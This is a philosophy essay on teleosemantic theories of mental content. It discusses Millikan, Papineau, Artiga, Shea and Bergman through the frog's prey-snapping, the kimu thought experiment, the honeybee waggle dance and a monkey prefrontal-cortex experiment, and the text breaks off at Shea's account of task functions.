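In Millikan's theory, a Normal explanation describes how a trait performed its function on the past occasions when it did so. The capital marks "Normal" as a technical term. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the heart as an example. The least detailed Normal explanation of how hearts have circulated blood includes a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A complete one would add that gravity stayed constant. The conditions included in a Normal explanation, called Normal conditions, needn't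 be common. A sperm cell can perform its function only if it meets an egg, and very few do.

For the frog, the theory works as follows:

1. The consumer of R is the set of mechanisms that aim and shoot the tongue. The producer is the visual system.
2. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog, because this effect explains why selection kept such mechanisms.
3. On some past occasions, the consumer performed this function. A dark speck crossed an ancestor's field of view, R occurred, the tongue hit the speck, and the frog swallowed and digested it.
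4. The least detailed explanation of these successes has to mention that there was food where the tongue went. R therefore represents that there is frog food at that place and time.

The place and time come from a rule that covers a whole set of states. Millikan's simplest example is the beaver, which slaps its tail on the water when danger approaches, so that other beavers dive. A splash at any time and place represents danger at that time and place. Instances of R also differ in when they occur and which place they concern, and one rule pairs each with food at that time and place.

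Frogs have always needed oxygen and gravity too, and a bad theory might include these in the content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters of Millikan avoid this by counting only conditions specific to R. Food at the right spot counts, but oxygen doesn't, because the frog needs it whether or not R occurs.

The pattern on the retina is harder to exclude, because it was present on the successful occasions and R would not have occurred without it. But retinal patterns don't feed frogs. Artiga also argues, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, that when we explain the consumer's success, we take R as given and ask what else had to be the case. The retinal pattern mattered only because it produced R, so once we take R as given, the pattern adds nothing to the explanation.

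Suppose an electrode produces R just as a fly passes the right spot. The tongue shoots out and the frog gets a meal, although no image of the fly caused R. If the frog instead watches a film of a fly, the pattern is on its retina and R occurs, but the frog gets no food. Whether the snap succeeds depends on whether a fly is there, whatever caused R. By the same reasoning, R's content includes being small, because the frog has to be able to swallow what it catches, but not being dark, which mattered only by making the cells fire.

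Millikan's theory assigns distal content to an innate state with a single cause at the eye, without an extra condition. This is a considerable advantage over the theories that start from inputs. Dretske needed an animal that could learn, Neander needed an ordering of means and ends, and Schulte needed constancy and naturalness. Millikan's theory also doesn't require R to be a reliable sign of food, as long as R coincided with food often enough for frogs to benefit.

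On this theory, R is false when the frog snaps at a pellet, because a pellet isn't food. Fodor doubted that selection could support this conclusion. Suppose that flies were the only small, dark, moving things where frogs evolved. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we could describe the frog's mechanism as detecting either. Millikan can answer that two properties that always occurred together needn't have made the same contribution to the frogs' survival. Frogs survived because what they swallowed fed them, and a small, dark, moving thing with no food value would not have helped them.

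In her earlier work, Millikan gave the content of the frog's inner state as "frog food". Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, cites a 1991 passage for this and notes that Millikan takes a different approach in a 2023 publication.

### False alarms and lucky successes

Papineau states the idea more generally. A consumer responds to R with a behaviour, B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end, E. R then represents the condition that ensures B will lead to E. For the vervets' eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival and the condition is the presence of an eagle.

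Papineau argues that selection would not have favoured false eagle calls even if most calls were false alarms. He says functions are always advantageous effects, and looking up at a cloud has no advantage. The calls were worth making because a needless glance does very little harm and missing a real eagle can be fatal. The same reasoning gives the result Artiga and Sebastián wanted for the predator that mistakes droneflies for honeybees. Turning away is useful only when the insect is a bee, so the predator's state represents a bee, however common droneflies become.

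A false representation can also lead to success by luck. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief that there was water in the stream was still false, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Papineau doesn't tie every content to survival. A desire for water has the specific function of getting water into the body, and it fulfils that function even if a faulty stomach then makes the water useless. Where a consumer's function is to build further representations, the contents can be quite modest. For example, some mechanisms in the visual system detect edges, and later ones use the results to construct representations of whole objects. The earlier states represent edges because the later mechanisms process them in a way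 that suits edges.

The convexity detectors may be a similar case. They don't move the tongue themselves. Their fibres end in one of four layers in the tectum, each of which maps the visual field. Lettvin and colleagues suggest that cells beneath could combine signals from these layers to determine which areas belong to a single object. If that is their function, a convexity detector could represent a small convex thing moving against the background, while a later state that controls the tongue represents food. The cautious description and "bug perceiver" could then both be right, but about different states. The 1959 recordings don't establish that the tectal cells have this function.

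### Too many conditions for success

The snap's success required more than food. An infected fly could kill the frog, and so could a crow standing nearby. Neander therefore argued that, on Millikan's theory, R represents something like "food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by", plus further conditions.

Her own example, which Bergman quotes, is the male hoverfly that chases females. His ancestors passed on their genes only when they chased a fertile female hoverfly that survived long enough to lay eggs that hatched into fertile offspring. If the content includes all these conditions, a male misrepresents when he chases a healthy female that a bat is about to eat. That is very hard to accept, since both the male and the female he is looking at could be just the same as in a case where he gets things right.

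Suppose that R occurs 100 times, always because something small, dark and moving goes past. In 70 cases it is a fly that the frog can digest, but 10 of those flies carry a fatal infection. If R represents food, it is false 30 times. But only 60 of the snaps help the frog to survive and breed, so the theory seems to make R false 40 times.

Millikan replies that the producer limits what R can represent. R could represent uninfected food only if the visual system had the function of producing states that correspond to uninfected food. To have that function, the system would have to be sensitive to something at the eye that carries information about infection, and she says nothing there does. Martínez answers that producers generally can detect such specific conditions, in the sense of "detect" that Millikan needs.

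Millikan's reply is difficult to sustain. Suppose that uninfected food is at a given spot in one moment out of 1,000, and that the probability rises to 0.6 when R occurs. What happens at the eye then carries a good deal of information about uninfected food, because most food is uninfected. Millikan could require the visual system to distinguish infected food from healthy food. It can't, so "uninfected" would drop out of the content. But the frog's visual system can't distinguish food from pellets either, so this stricter requirement would remove "food" as well. The reply also gives the input side a larger role than Millikan's original theory seemed to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether it departs from that theory.

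Another reply is that the absence of poison or crows is only the absence of interference, and causal explanations don't usually list everything that could have interfered but didn't. Artiga accepts that this removes some of the unwanted conditions, but he thinks several properties still explain the consumer's success, including being nutritious, being small and containing certain proteins.

Papineau's notion of a specific function was partly meant for this kind of problem. If a frog catches a fly but fails to digest it, the failure is in the stomach, because the tongue has done its job. He concludes that the specific function of the frog's consumer is to catch flying insects, so R represents a flying insect. Bergman asks why the function isn't to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects, since no other part of the frog has the job of keeping poisonous ones out. One could answer that catching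 a poisonous insect is bad luck and no part has failed, because the most immediate effect of the snap is to get the thing into the frog's mouth. But snapping at a pellet has the same immediate effect, so by this standard it succeeds too, and R represents little more than something small within reach.

### Animals that seek out red

Paul Pietroski objects that the theory can give a state a content that has nothing to do with what the animal can perceive. He imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu enjoy being in B, so those with the mutation climb the nearest hill each morning to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at that time, and the mutation spreads only because the climb keeps kimu away from them.

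On Millikan's theory, B represents that the place is free of snorf, because that condition explains why going there helped. On this theory, nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this incredible. A kimu alive today may never have met a snorf, and might not recognise one if it saw it. If somebody planted a red flag among snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

Millikan accepts the result. She says that B means something like "fewer snorf this way", and that we have to distinguish the property a state represents from the property that causes it. Otherwise, she asks, how could a tortoise think that there is food in a certain direction? Being nutritious is invisible, so it can't be what acts on the tortoise's eyes.

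The flag supports Pietroski less than it seems to, because it shows only that red causes B, which Millikan never denied. She can say that the kimu walking towards the flag are making a mistake, just as a frog does when it snaps at a pellet. The two cases have the same structure, so someone who accepts that the frog's state represents "frog food" has little reason to deny that B represents "no snorf here". But for the same reason, the kimu may lead us to doubt what the theory says about frogs. On Neander's rival theory, B represents red, and the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving.

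Carolyn Price, who holds a theory much like Millikan's, defends the "no snorf" content because it makes better sense of what the kimu do. Avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills to look at sunrises, so wanting to see red may be reason enough. Price also assumes that content defined by past success can help explain behaviour, which some critics regard as circular.

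The content of a perceptual state may not have to supply a good reason for acting. As in her account of the toad, Neander wants content to explain how vision works, starting from surface features. She and Schulte both object that Millikan's theory can imply that a simple animal represents only the hidden, useful property. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) criticizes the debate for relying too much on intuition and proposes an empirical test of theories of content. Papineau's point about edge detectors partly answers the objection to Millikan, because it lets the earlier stages of vision represent surface features. But it doesn't help when a single state leads straight from the eye to the muscles, as the kimu's state B is meant to.

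### The property that explains the others

Artiga thinks Millikan's theory solves the distality problem but not the property problem. Looking at the consumer rules out the retinal pattern as the content, but many properties of what the frog swallowed help explain the frog's success. He proposes keeping her theory and adding a second step.

The first step is to collect every property that the least detailed Normal explanation has to include. These properties tend to occur together, and the second step is to find the one that best explains why. That property is the content. One property usually explains better than another if it accounts for more of the rest. Artiga compares this with cystic fibrosis. People with the disease often have both inflamed lungs and reduced fertility, and the disease helps to explain both symptoms, but neither symptom explains the disease.

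His main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that stay silent until a target of about 1° to 2° moves in the right direction, and which catches its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. The first step then gives a set of properties:

{being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious, being able to fly}

Being a mosquito explains why the thing is small, nutritious and able to fly, since all three result from how mosquitoes develop. Being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it can fly. The neurons therefore represent that there is a mosquito. Similarly, Artiga says that toads that snap at pieces of cardboard falsely represent that there is a fly, and his theory treats the frog in the same way.

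Martínez introduced the idea that the relations between the properties matter, identifying the content with a natural kind whose underlying mechanism keeps the properties together. Artiga's version is less restrictive because it also allows an animal to represent redness, which may not be a natural kind of this sort. If the first step yields only one property, that property is the content.

The second step also helps with over-rich content. The absence of a crow doesn't explain why a fly is small or nutritious, so the second step excludes it even if the first lets it in. But the second step can only choose among the properties that the first supplies. Red helped the kimu only by causing B, so the first step doesn't supply it, and Artiga's theory seems to leave the kimu representing the absence of snorf.

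Real dragonflies eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects as well as mosquitoes, so no single kind explains why the properties occur together in every case. Artiga accepts that the content is then "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on, and regards "bug" as a fair approximation. The same would be true of a frog with a varied diet. This content is still a disjunction, though a milder one than "fly or pellet" because it leaves pellets out.

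The table compares Artiga's "fly" with the contents that Neander, Millikan and Papineau give. The last column covers the case in which the frog's ancestors ate only flies.

| What goes past the frog | Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Frog food (Millikan) | A flying insect (Papineau) | A fly (Artiga) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | True | True | True | True |
| A poisonous fly | True | False | True | True |
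| An edible moth | True | True | True | False |
| A dangling piece of meat | True | True | False | False |
| A pellet | True | False | False | False |

The meat is an awkward case for Artiga. The frog snaps, swallows and gets a meal, so the snap has served its function, yet R is false. He could reply that the frog was lucky, like the monkey that found a pool on its way to a dry stream. But the monkey succeeded in an unusual way, whereas the frog's snap succeeded as snaps always have, by catching something nutritious that the frog then digested. "Fly" does have the advantage of explaining why the frog's prey has the properties it has. It is less clear why this should decide what the frog's state represents, when the snap would work equally well on any food that moved in the same way.

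### Accepting more than one content

Nicholas Agar combines several of the candidates, so that R represents "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga objects that a theory which includes every relevant property gets a single content only by making that content implausible. Bergman thinks R has several separate contents at once, rather than one combined content. A pellet makes Agar's content false, whereas on Bergman's view it makes one of R's contents true and another false.

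Bergman's argument starts from the disagreement between Neander and Millikan. They have different theories of the frog, and they also disagree about which answer a good theory should give, so neither can use the frog to test the other's theory. Neander wants content to reflect what the animal can tell apart, and Millikan wants it to make sense of what the animal does. Both aims are reasonable, but they lead to different answers for the frog. Bergman concludes that the best explanation of the deadlock is that there is no single right answer.

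The candidates are related, however. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things to track flies, and it tracks flies to track food. Moving along this series makes R less likely to be true but makes a true R more valuable to the frog. In the invented figures above, "small, dark and moving" is true on all 100 occasions, "food" on 70 and "uninfected food" on 60, and the average benefit of a true R rises at each step. The indeterminacy is also limited, since nobody thinks that R represents distant helicopters. In 2021 Bergman compared this limited indeterminacy with vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair, and people communicate well with it. By 2024 he thought that vagueness was probably a different phenomenon.

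Bergman argues in the later paper that several contents can serve the purposes people expect a single content to serve. Each sets a standard that R can fail to meet, so R can still misrepresent, but it can do so to a greater or lesser degree and in some respects but not others. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right that something small is moving past and wrong that it is food. R also raises the probability of both conditions, and in the frog's usual surroundings the snap makes sense given either. The drawback is that philosophers usually take truth to be all or nothing. Bergman suggests that correctness for representations may not be the same thing as truth, and admits that he would then need to explain how we manage to call representations true.

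The view would be much less attractive if it applied to human beliefs, which seem to have definite contents. Bergman argues that it needn't apply to them, because beliefs have many possible causes and uses. He imagines a frog that can learn. After swallowing some unpleasant pellets, it stops producing R when it hears the pop of an air gun just before something small flies past. If R meant "something small, dark and moving", the frog would now be missing things it used to represent correctly, and learning would have made it worse at representing its surroundings. It is more natural to say that R was about flies or food all along and that the frog has become better at recognising them.

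At the upper end of the series, a belief can combine with other beliefs and desires to produce many kinds of behaviour, so the requirements of one kind can't fix its content. Its content is instead the condition that helps all these kinds of behaviour succeed. For the belief that there is water in the stream, that condition is that there is water in the stream. Bergman calls this argument somewhat impressionistic. He also concedes, in response to a suggestion from Schulte, that the learning frog's state might change its content as its triggers change.

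Real frogs can learn very little of this kind, so Bergman holds that in them R represents something small, dark and moving, and also a fly, and also food. This is a reasonable response to the property problem, where the candidates are all properties of one thing in front of the frog. It is riskier for the distality problem, because the basic version of teleosemantics that Bergman defends in 2024 also allows R to represent the image on the frog's retina. He grants that there may be good reasons to exclude such contents. Millikan's focus on the consumer provides one, because the image does not feed the frog. But she takes R as given and asks what else the snap needed, and this also excludes being dark. Anyone who uses her argument to exclude the retinal image therefore has to give up part of the content that Neander wanted to keep.

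## The honeybee dance: whether use alone can explain success

Millikan's theory derives the content of the frog's visual state from the frog's successful snaps. People ordinarily reason the other way and explain an animal's success by saying that it represented things correctly. For example, a honeybee found nectar because another bee's dance correctly showed where the nectar was. Critics of Millikan argue that a theory that derives content from success can't properly account for such explanations. The dance is a good test because the producer and the consumer are separate animals and anyone can observe the signal between them.

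### From a dance to a place

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and repeatedly runs in a straight line while waggling its body. The angle between the run and the vertical gives the angle between the flight to the nectar and the sun, and the time spent waggling gives the distance. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats the dancing bee as the producer and the bees that follow the dance and then fly out as the consumers.

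In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling corresponds to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If distance is proportional to time, each second stands for 200 metres:

- distance = 200 metres × seconds of waggling
- direction = direction of the sun + angle of the run, measured clockwise from vertical

Suppose a bee waggles for three seconds at 60° to the right of vertical, while the sun is in the south-east, at a compass bearing of 135°. The dance represents that there is nectar 600 metres from the hive at a bearing of 195°, a little west of south.

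On Millikan's theory, the dance has this content because of what the followers do. They fly 600 metres at that bearing and start to forage, and such flights helped past colonies only when there was nectar where the bees landed. As with the frog, only conditions specific to the signal count. "There is nectar somewhere near the hive" is therefore too general, because different dances send the followers to different places.

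The dance is false if there is no nectar at that place, whatever the reason. A farmer may have mown the field since the dancer left it, or the flowers may be only 400 metres away and the dancer waggled for a second too long. The dance can also be true by luck, if the dancer waggled for too long but there are other flowers at 600 metres. Correctness of this kind matters because it helps to explain why some flights succeed and others fail. Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, doesn't think that it prescribes what a bee ought to do.

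### The objection

When a follower finds nectar, the obvious explanation is that the dance was true. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued briefly in 1996, and Shea at length in *Consumers need information*, that Millikan's theory makes this explanation almost empty. If the content of a dance is the condition under which the flight succeeds, then the dance is true when that condition holds, and the explanation becomes "the flight succeeded because the conditions for its success held". Shea compares this with the joke in Molière's *Le malade imaginaire* that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep.

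Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, sets the argument out in numbered premises. Adapted to the bees and divided a little more finely, it runs:

1. On the standard theory, a dance represents a condition because that condition explains why flights prompted by such dances succeeded.
2. So to say that a dance is true is only to say that the condition for success held.
3. Saying that the condition for success held doesn't explain why a flight succeeded.
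4. So, on the standard theory, the truth of a dance doesn't explain why a flight succeeded.
5. But the truth of a dance does help to explain why a flight succeeded.
6. So the standard theory is false.

Shea accepts the argument and changes the theory described in step 1. Millikan disputes step 3, and Artiga disputes steps 2 and 3. One could also deny step 5 and say that truth never really explains success. Artiga advises against this, partly because it would be odd to put so much effort into a theory of content and then say that content explains nothing.

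Shea allows that truth has some explanatory value on the standard theory. If we learn that a bee succeeded because a dance was true, we learn that it didn't find the flowers by accident and that its flight belongs to a familiar pattern. But Shea calls this explanation thin, because it doesn't show why acting on true dances should lead to nectar. On the standard theory, he says, "it just did in the past, and it does still".

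### Adding an input condition

Shea's remedy, which he calls infotel-semantics, keeps Millikan's output condition and adds that the signal must carry information about what it represents. The signal has to make what it represents more likely, not merely change its probability, within some region and period and for a common natural reason. With the dance, the reason is that bees dance after visiting flowers. The information must also help explain, in evolutionary terms, why the signalling system exists. In a note to his 2018 book, Shea says more carefully that the signal should have carried the information while selection was taking place. So if someone moves bees to a place where their dances no longer correlate with nectar, the dances can still be false rather than meaningless.

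Suppose that a certain place has nectar in 5% of the hours when no bee dances for it and in 80% of the hours when one does (the figures are invented). The dance then carries information about nectar at that place, and we can say this without mentioning anybody's success. Shea can therefore say more about why the follower did well. The dances depend on where the nectar is, and the flights depend on the dances, so it was no coincidence that the bee went where the nectar was.

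Shea wants to keep success out of his definition, so not every notion of information would help him. Mann counts a dance as transmitting information insofar as following it improves a bee's chance of finding food. This is a sensible measure for studying communication, but it would bring success back into Shea's definition.

The input condition makes a clear difference when a signal's past successes were luck. In one imaginary case, bees dance at random, and there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun in 30% of all hours. Followers that flew there after two seconds of vertical waggling found nectar often enough to make the trips worthwhile. The nectar explains why those flights succeeded, so Millikan's output condition gives the dance the content "there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun". On Shea's theory the dance does not have that content, because the chance of nectar is 30%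 whether or not a bee performs the dance.

Shea's answer seems better here. The random dance gets bees out of the hive, but a bell that rang at random and sent them to the same place would do as much. Millikan might answer that a random dancer lacks the function of dancing when there is nectar, a function that the standard theory, as Artiga states it, also requires. But it is doubtful that this requirement excludes the case. *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* quotes a passage in which Millikan derives the producer's function from the way the consumer reads the signs, and says that whatever the signs naturally indicate "drops out as entirely irrelevant". In practice the two theories will seldom disagree about such cases, because selection is unlikely to preserve a signal that gives the consumer no information when a colony that flew out at random without dancing would do just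 as well.

### Three difficulties for the remedy

Artiga argues that information of this kind is too common to explain success in the way Shea needs. In his example, female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males of their own species, and predatory *Photuris versicolor* fireflies imitate the flashes and eat the males that come. When a male sees a flash, his brain state raises the probability that a willing female is nearby, but also that a predator is. The state carries information about both the condition for success and something that would prevent it, so Artiga doubts that carrying information can explain why the male succeeds. Shea could reply that he never meant information to explain this alone, and that the male succeeds when the flash comes from a female.

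A more serious difficulty is that false signals carry the same information as true ones. Suppose two bees perform the same three-second dance on different days, and there is nectar at the indicated place only on the first day. Both dances belong to a type that raises the chance of nectar to 80%. The information therefore can't explain why the first day's followers succeeded and the second day's failed. Shea could say that only true dances carry information, but then no representation could be false, as with Dretske's requirement of certainty.

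This objection limits the remedy without making it pointless. The information explains why following dances is a good policy, since it leads to nectar 80% of the time instead of 5%. It doesn't explain why the policy worked on one day and not another, because that depends on whether the nectar was there.

Artiga's other objection concerns new dances. Perhaps no bee has ever danced for nectar exactly 235 metres away at some particular angle. If one now does so and there is no nectar there, the dance has never occurred together with what it represents, so Artiga says that it carries no information and that Shea's theory gives it no content. But Shea's definition refers to chances, which needn't be past frequencies. Given how bees produce dances, the chance of nectar at 235 metres when this dance occurs can be high even if the dance has never occurred before. The historical part of the condition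 is harder to defend, since a new dance has no past in which it carried information. Shea would have to apply that part to the whole system of dances. On the standard theory, likewise, evolution selected a rule pairing dances with places, not each dance separately.

### Millikan's reply

Millikan replied to Shea in the same issue of the journal. She agrees that simple signalling systems depend on information, though she prefers her own notion of "locally recurrent natural information". Shea (2008), reviewing the book where she develops this notion, explains that the correlations animals rely on usually hold only for a limited time and in a limited area, and can be far from perfect. Artiga finds Shea's notion of information very similar to Millikan's. But Millikan denies that we need to mention information when we explain a success by the truth of a signal. She thinks information instead explains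 how producers make true signals often enough.

She also thinks her critics have overlooked the kind of explanation she has in mind. Millikan's earlier essay *Explanation in Biopsychology* describes what she calls normalizing explanations, which explain an event by showing how it conforms to, or departs from, the proper working of a system with a function. In one of her examples, a washing machine fails to fill because somebody put the soap straight into the tub. The rising suds trip the switch that cuts off the water, which should happen only when the tub is full. This explanation identifies the step that went wrong without relying on a law that washing machines always fill. Millikan thinks the study of minds needn't rely on such laws either, because biological mechanisms fail so often.

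Similarly, if we say a follower came back empty because the dance was false, we locate the fault in the signal rather than in the bee's wings or its reading of the dance. If we say another follower succeeded because the dance was true, we say that the system worked as it did when it helped past colonies. This is a real explanation, so step 3 is too strong. According to Artiga, Millikan agrees with Shea that such an explanation rules out other causes of success, but denies that it is as thin as Shea suggests.

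Shea is still right that we would understand the success better if we knew why the system works. Part of the reason is that bees dance according to where they have been, so a fuller explanation would involve information. But information needn't be part of the definition of content for that reason. Godfrey-Smith calls truth a "fuel for success", and the comparison supports Millikan here. We can explain a car's arrival by saying that it had enough petrol, and explain separately how petrol drives an engine, without making the second explanation part of the definition of petrol.

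### Artiga's defence

Artiga argues that the standard theory isn't circular because it defines content only by past successes. A drug's dormitive virtue is a disposition to put people to sleep now, whereas the content of today's dance depends only on earlier flights. Biologists similarly distinguish between calling a trait an adaptation, which concerns its history, and calling it adaptive, which concerns its present usefulness. Elephants' tusks are probably adaptations, but they are no longer adaptive because hunters kill elephants for their ivory.

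This removes the strict circle, since the definition of the dance's content doesn't include the success we want to explain. Artiga extends the answer to ancestral bees, saying that the content of each dance depended on still earlier flights. The first successful flights then came too early for truth to explain them, which is easy enough to accept. But Shea had anticipated the appeal to the past and replies that it makes the explanation no more substantial. If we can say only that flights like this one used to succeed in conditions like these, we have a generalisation that covers the new case but gives us little understanding of it.

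Artiga also points out that the standard theory requires more than past success. It requires a producer and a consumer that evolved to cooperate, each with its own function. Shea allows that a richer definition can help. If pain is defined as whatever causes avoidance, it doesn't explain avoidance, but it may do so if the definition also mentions bodily damage and anxiety. The requirements about the producer and consumer help only a little, because their functions also depend on past success.

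New dances give Artiga a better argument. If no bee has danced for this place before, the dance's content can't come from past flights there. It comes from the rule that pairs dances with places, which served earlier bees elsewhere. Calling the new dance true therefore means that the dancer has used this rule to get a new case right, not that an old situation has occurred again.

His most direct answer is about truth itself. The claim that the three-second dance is true combines two claims:

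- The dance represents that there is nectar 600 metres away at a bearing of 195°.
- There is nectar 600 metres away at a bearing of 195°.

Past successes help to make the first claim true but have nothing to do with the second, which is about flowers. Step 2 of the argument is therefore wrong. The standard theory identifies the nectar by its contribution to success, but the nectar is still a condition in the world that can explain a success. Similarly, a chemist might first identify morphine as whatever in opium makes people sleepy, but saying that a patient fell asleep because there was morphine in the syrup would still be informative. These explanations look empty only if we keep calling the morphine "whatever makes people sleepy" or the nectar "the condition for success".

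This seems to remove the circularity without Shea's input condition. That condition still helps decide whether random dances have content, but it was meant to solve a different problem. On Artiga's answer, however, the claim about the flowers seems to explain most of the bee's success. The bee flew to a certain place and there was nectar there. It is less clear what we add by saying that the dance *represented* the nectar.

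### Whether content has a causal role

Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, argues that on output theories, content adds nothing to the causal explanation of behaviour. If a state gets its content from its effects, having that content can't explain those effects. The content would be a by-product of processes that already work without it. Bernache Maldonado is willing to grant that such states have content, and the objection isn't the familiar one that contents are abstract and so can't cause anything.

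Three seconds of waggling affect a follower bee's senses, and its nervous system responds by producing a 600-metre flight. An exact duplicate of the follower with no evolutionary history would make the same flight. Millikan accepts something close to this. She says that having a function is "causally impotent", because a function depends on history and having a certain history gives a thing no causal powers. She concludes that reasons can't be causes *as reasons*.

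The best available answer is that content explains why the mechanism exists, rather than what triggers it. The waggling and the bee's nervous system explain why this bee flew 600 metres. But we have to mention nectar to explain why bees have a nervous system that turns three seconds of waggling into a flight of 600 metres and not 300. When bees danced for three seconds, there was often nectar 600 metres away, so colonies whose followers flew that far got more food. Dretske similarly said that, in learning, what a state indicates can explain how an animal came to be wired as it is.

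The dance mechanism exists because nectar at the right distance made the bees' flights successful, and the dance has its content because of this. The content doesn't explain why the mechanism exists, just as Shea warns that having a function doesn't explain why a trait exists. On Shea's present view too, correctness conditions are among the conditions that explain how selection stabilised a useful outcome.

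This partly answers Bernache Maldonado, who is right that followers of the earliest dances flew out before there was any content to explain their flights. But the mechanism has lasted a very long time since then, and later bees inherited it partly because earlier dances, which already had content, were true often enough. In later generations, content is therefore not just a by-product of the mechanism, although it still doesn't help cause any particular bee's flight.

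Robert Cummins and his colleagues conclude instead that content must exist before use. As Bernache Maldonado reports, they point out that a neural network has to learn to use structures it hasn't yet used, and that training treats its early responses as errors. They think these responses can be errors only if the network's input patterns already have content. Suppose honeybees' dances had matched the nectar's location before any other bees followed them. On this view, the first followers to fly the wrong way would have misread dances that already meant something. Bernache Maldonado doubts this inference with good reason, because a response can be an error if it fails to achieve what the system is learning to do, even if the input has no content yet.

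A sceptic can still say that we can describe the mechanism's history without the word "true", since there was nectar where the bees flew, and colonies with food survived. Frances Egan raises this kind of objection to Shea's later theory, which combines input and output conditions. She argues that correlations and their effects explain the organism's success, and that calling the states representations is only a convenient gloss. Shea replies that we need representation to understand why some outcomes count as successes and others don't. This reply seems weak for the bees, because the selected function of the flight already explains why getting nectar counts as a success and getting tired doesn't.

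The word "true" is easier to defend for its generality. With 36 directions and 20 distances, there would be 720 different dances, each requiring nectar in a different place. We could state the condition for success separately for each dance, but "Followers tend to find nectar when the dance is true" covers all 720, as well as any dance that no bee has yet performed. It does this without adding a further cause to the nectar, the waggling and the nervous system.

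## Prefrontal neurons in a colour and motion task: requiring both information and use

A honeybee's signal is easy to separate from its users. In a mammal's brain, many thousands of neurons affect one another before the animal moves, and there may be no single mechanism that counts as the consumer. Shea's 2018 theory, designed partly for such cases, requires both information and use, like his earlier proposal about the dance, but doesn't need a dedicated consumer. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) describes one of his test cases, an experiment with monkeys. The monkeys' neurons carried information about two features of a display, although only one feature at a time had much effect on what the monkeys did.

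### Coloured dots and a changing rule

Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots in which more dots moved one way, left or right, than the other. They answered by moving their eyes to one of two targets. Under the motion rule, a monkey earned a reward by choosing the target on the side most dots were moving towards. Under the colour rule, it earned a reward by choosing the target that matched the more common colour. The rule could change from one trial to the next, and the shape and colour of the point the monkey fixed its gaze on showed which rule applied.

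The dots appeared for 0.75 seconds. After a delay of between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds, the fixation point disappeared and the monkey made its choice. The experimenters varied the strength of the motion and the colour at random. For monkey A, the average strengths were 5, 15 or 50% for motion in either direction, and 6, 18 or 50% for either colour. That gives 36 combinations, each of which could occur under either rule. When a patch was strongly leftward and slightly green, the monkey therefore had to look left under the motion rule and at the green target under the colour rule.

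Monkey A completed 163,187 trials in 80 sessions, and monkey F completed 123,550 in 60. Both learned the task well. Their choices depended strongly on the feature that mattered under the current rule and only weakly on the other feature.

Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and carry out eye movements. They analysed 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 that mixed signals from several neurons. They made most of these recordings in separate sessions and pooled them afterwards to form the "population" they describe.

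### What reached the prefrontal cortex

Mante and colleagues wanted to test the widely held view that the brain ignores an irrelevant feature by filtering it out in the visual areas, before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Single neurons were hard to interpret because the firing of each one typically varied with the choice, the rule, the motion and the colour all at once. So the researchers treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space with one dimension for each recording. They then used regression to find four directions in that space, one for each variable. The further the activity moved along the motion direction, for example, the stronger the motion signal.

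The prefrontal activity still reflected the irrelevant feature. In monkey A, motion and colour each shifted the activity by a similar amount whether or not they mattered on that trial. Strong motion under the colour rule shifted it further than medium motion under the motion rule, yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the medium motion had a large effect. So the amount of information present can't have determined whether the monkey acted on it.

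In monkey F, the motion results were the same, but colour produced much the same pattern of activity as a choice did, so the researchers could neither accept nor reject early filtering for colour. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) used a new method of analysis in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* and also found that the prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

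To see how one signal could matter under one rule and not the other, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on a similar task without prescribing a method, and worked out what it had learned. A brief pulse of motion evidence pushed the network's activity towards one of the choices under both rules. The network's connections then strengthened this push under the motion rule and reversed it under the colour rule. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, though its motion and colour signals lasted until the dots disappeared, while the monkeys' faded sooner.

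This is one way the monkeys' brains could have worked. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to monkeys' prefrontal responses and found that two mechanisms fit equally well. The rule could change the dynamics within the prefrontal cortex, or it could subtly change the signals coming in. So we don't yet know how the irrelevant feature loses its influence, but there is good evidence that information about it was present.

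### A machine that finds its charger

Shea starts with a system's *task functions*, which are outcomes that meet two conditions. First, the system produces the outcome robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite some interference. Second, the system is disposed to produce the outcome because, in the past, that outcome contributed to natural selection, to learning from feedback or to the organism's own survival. (Shea also allows task functions that come from a designer, but sets them aside because they depend on the designer's mind.) Obtaining the juice reward is a task function of a trained monkey.

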